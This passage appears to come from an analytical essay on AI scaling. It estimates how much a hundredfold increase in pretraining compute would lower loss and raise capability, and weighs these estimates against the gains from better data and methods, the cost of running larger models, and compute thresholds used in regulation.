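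The scaling law gives developers a reason to divide a gigawatt site's computation between pretraining and other uses. If pretraining gets only a tenth of the computation, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the loss still falls by 0.042 nat with the original formula or 0.028 with the refit, about 60% of the full drop. On the post-training view, we would expect companies to divide the computation this way, and a large gain in capability would then come with a smaller loss drop than the headline calculation gives.

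### What a sceptic would expect

A sceptic would object that the smaller run uses 1% of the larger run's compute and gets within 4% of its loss. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the larger model also has ten times as many parameters, so generating each token takes roughly ten times as much compute. High running costs were also a problem for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew in favour of a cheaper model. Increasing training compute another hundredfold would take about a hundred gigawatts for three months and lower the loss by only another 0.036 nat under the original formula, or 0.021 under the refit.

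GPT-4.5 scored ten AECI points more than GPT-4o with ten times the computation, so a hundredfold increase might bring roughly 20 points. A loss drop of 0.07 nats would bring a similar gain at the rate of two to four points per hundredth of a nat, which held between some of OpenAI's models. The sceptic would expect somewhat better results on most tests, no surprising abilities, and few customers willing to pay the full price.

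A gain of 20 ECI points would be more than modest, though. At the recent rates of 14 to 29 points a year, it would equal eight to 17 months of progress. By the rough link between the ECI and METR's time horizon, it would mean the model could do tasks 16 times as long. Going from two-hour tasks to 32-hour ones would change how companies use the model, regardless of how much the average loss changed.

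The indexes may also mislead. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that people build benchmarks largely in response to what models can already do, so two indexes can share the same distortion and appear to confirm each other.

### Why recent history doesn't settle the question

The last hundredfold increase in computation isn't a clean test of these views, because the developers of recent models changed much more than scale.

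The best evidence of this is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The company clarified that this figure includes RL, according to backslashN. Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP for any single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

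This matters for regulation as well as forecasting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, so leading models can fall below the threshold. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

A rough calculation suggests that scale alone does not explain the 22% fall in Anthropic's total loss between Claude 1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Going from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP removes 21% to 25% of the reducible loss, depending on the formula. If Claude 1 took about as much computation as GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, scale could explain the whole fall only if the loss floor on Anthropic's test text were near zero. Nobody thinks ordinary text is that predictable, so better data and methods must have caused much of the fall.

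Both of those conditions are uncertain. Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, and estimates that methods available only after its pretraining help about as much as tripling the computation. A developer with those methods would therefore need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5. If Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is closer to the truth, scale contributed more than Anthropic's statement suggests.

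Controlled experiments at small scale also point to better data and methods as sources of capability gains. Patel and Han trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved scores as much as using 12 times the computation, and better models as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they matched a roughly 44-fold increase in computation, which on a log scale is most of the way to a hundredfold increase, without any more chips.

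Their result may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from rougher text. They also think newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. Runs with ten thousand chips fail in ways that small ones don't, and a compute saving measured at 10^19 FLOP doesn't count the large runs that would have failed without the newer designs.

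OpenAI's recent history doesn't isolate the effect of scale either. According to gw, the steep fall in next-token loss in 2026 came from both two years of delayed research and a rapid increase in scale, and no public information shows how much each contributed.

Increasing training compute a hundredfold with an unchanged recipe resembles Du and colleagues' experiment, where models with the same training text and equal loss had equal scores. So a loss drop that comes purely from scale may be a better guide to capability than the drops of the past two years, which came partly from changes in the training text. But Du and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, and no one has published the same comparison anywhere near 10^27 FLOP.

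### What must hold for the change to be modest or large

The gain in capability depends mainly on how much the loss on decisive tokens falls when the reducible loss halves. If it also halves, tasks that the older model solves between 1% and 50% of the time gain roughly 10 to 25 percentage points in success rate before any RL, and with strong RL, problems it almost never solved become solvable. If most of the improvement goes to phrasing, names and formatting, the same 0.07 nat drop produces a model that predicts text slightly better but improves little at anything else.

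Three other things could make the change modest even if the decisive tokens improve. The developer may run out of fresh text, which cuts the predicted drop to about 0.035 nat. It may compare the new model with one trained on 10^26 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25, in which case the older model already has much of the gain. Or evaluators may test the new model on things that earlier models already do well, as most casual users would.

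A large change in capability also depends on what follows pretraining. The developer must keep enough computation for RL, and the model must use little enough computation per token to reason at length. This favours a smaller model trained on more text, which according to the formulas achieves almost all of the same drop in loss.

Before paying for the full run, a developer could test the main condition by training two pilot models with the same recipe, at a hundredth and a thirtieth of the final computation, and measuring their loss on worked solutions to problems that a program can check. If that loss falls from the smaller pilot to the larger at least as fast as the estimated reducible loss on ordinary text, the case for a large change is much stronger. Training each pilot once would take about 4% of the full run's computation, but Delphi's results suggest training each several times, because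 forecasts from a single run per size were about three times worse.
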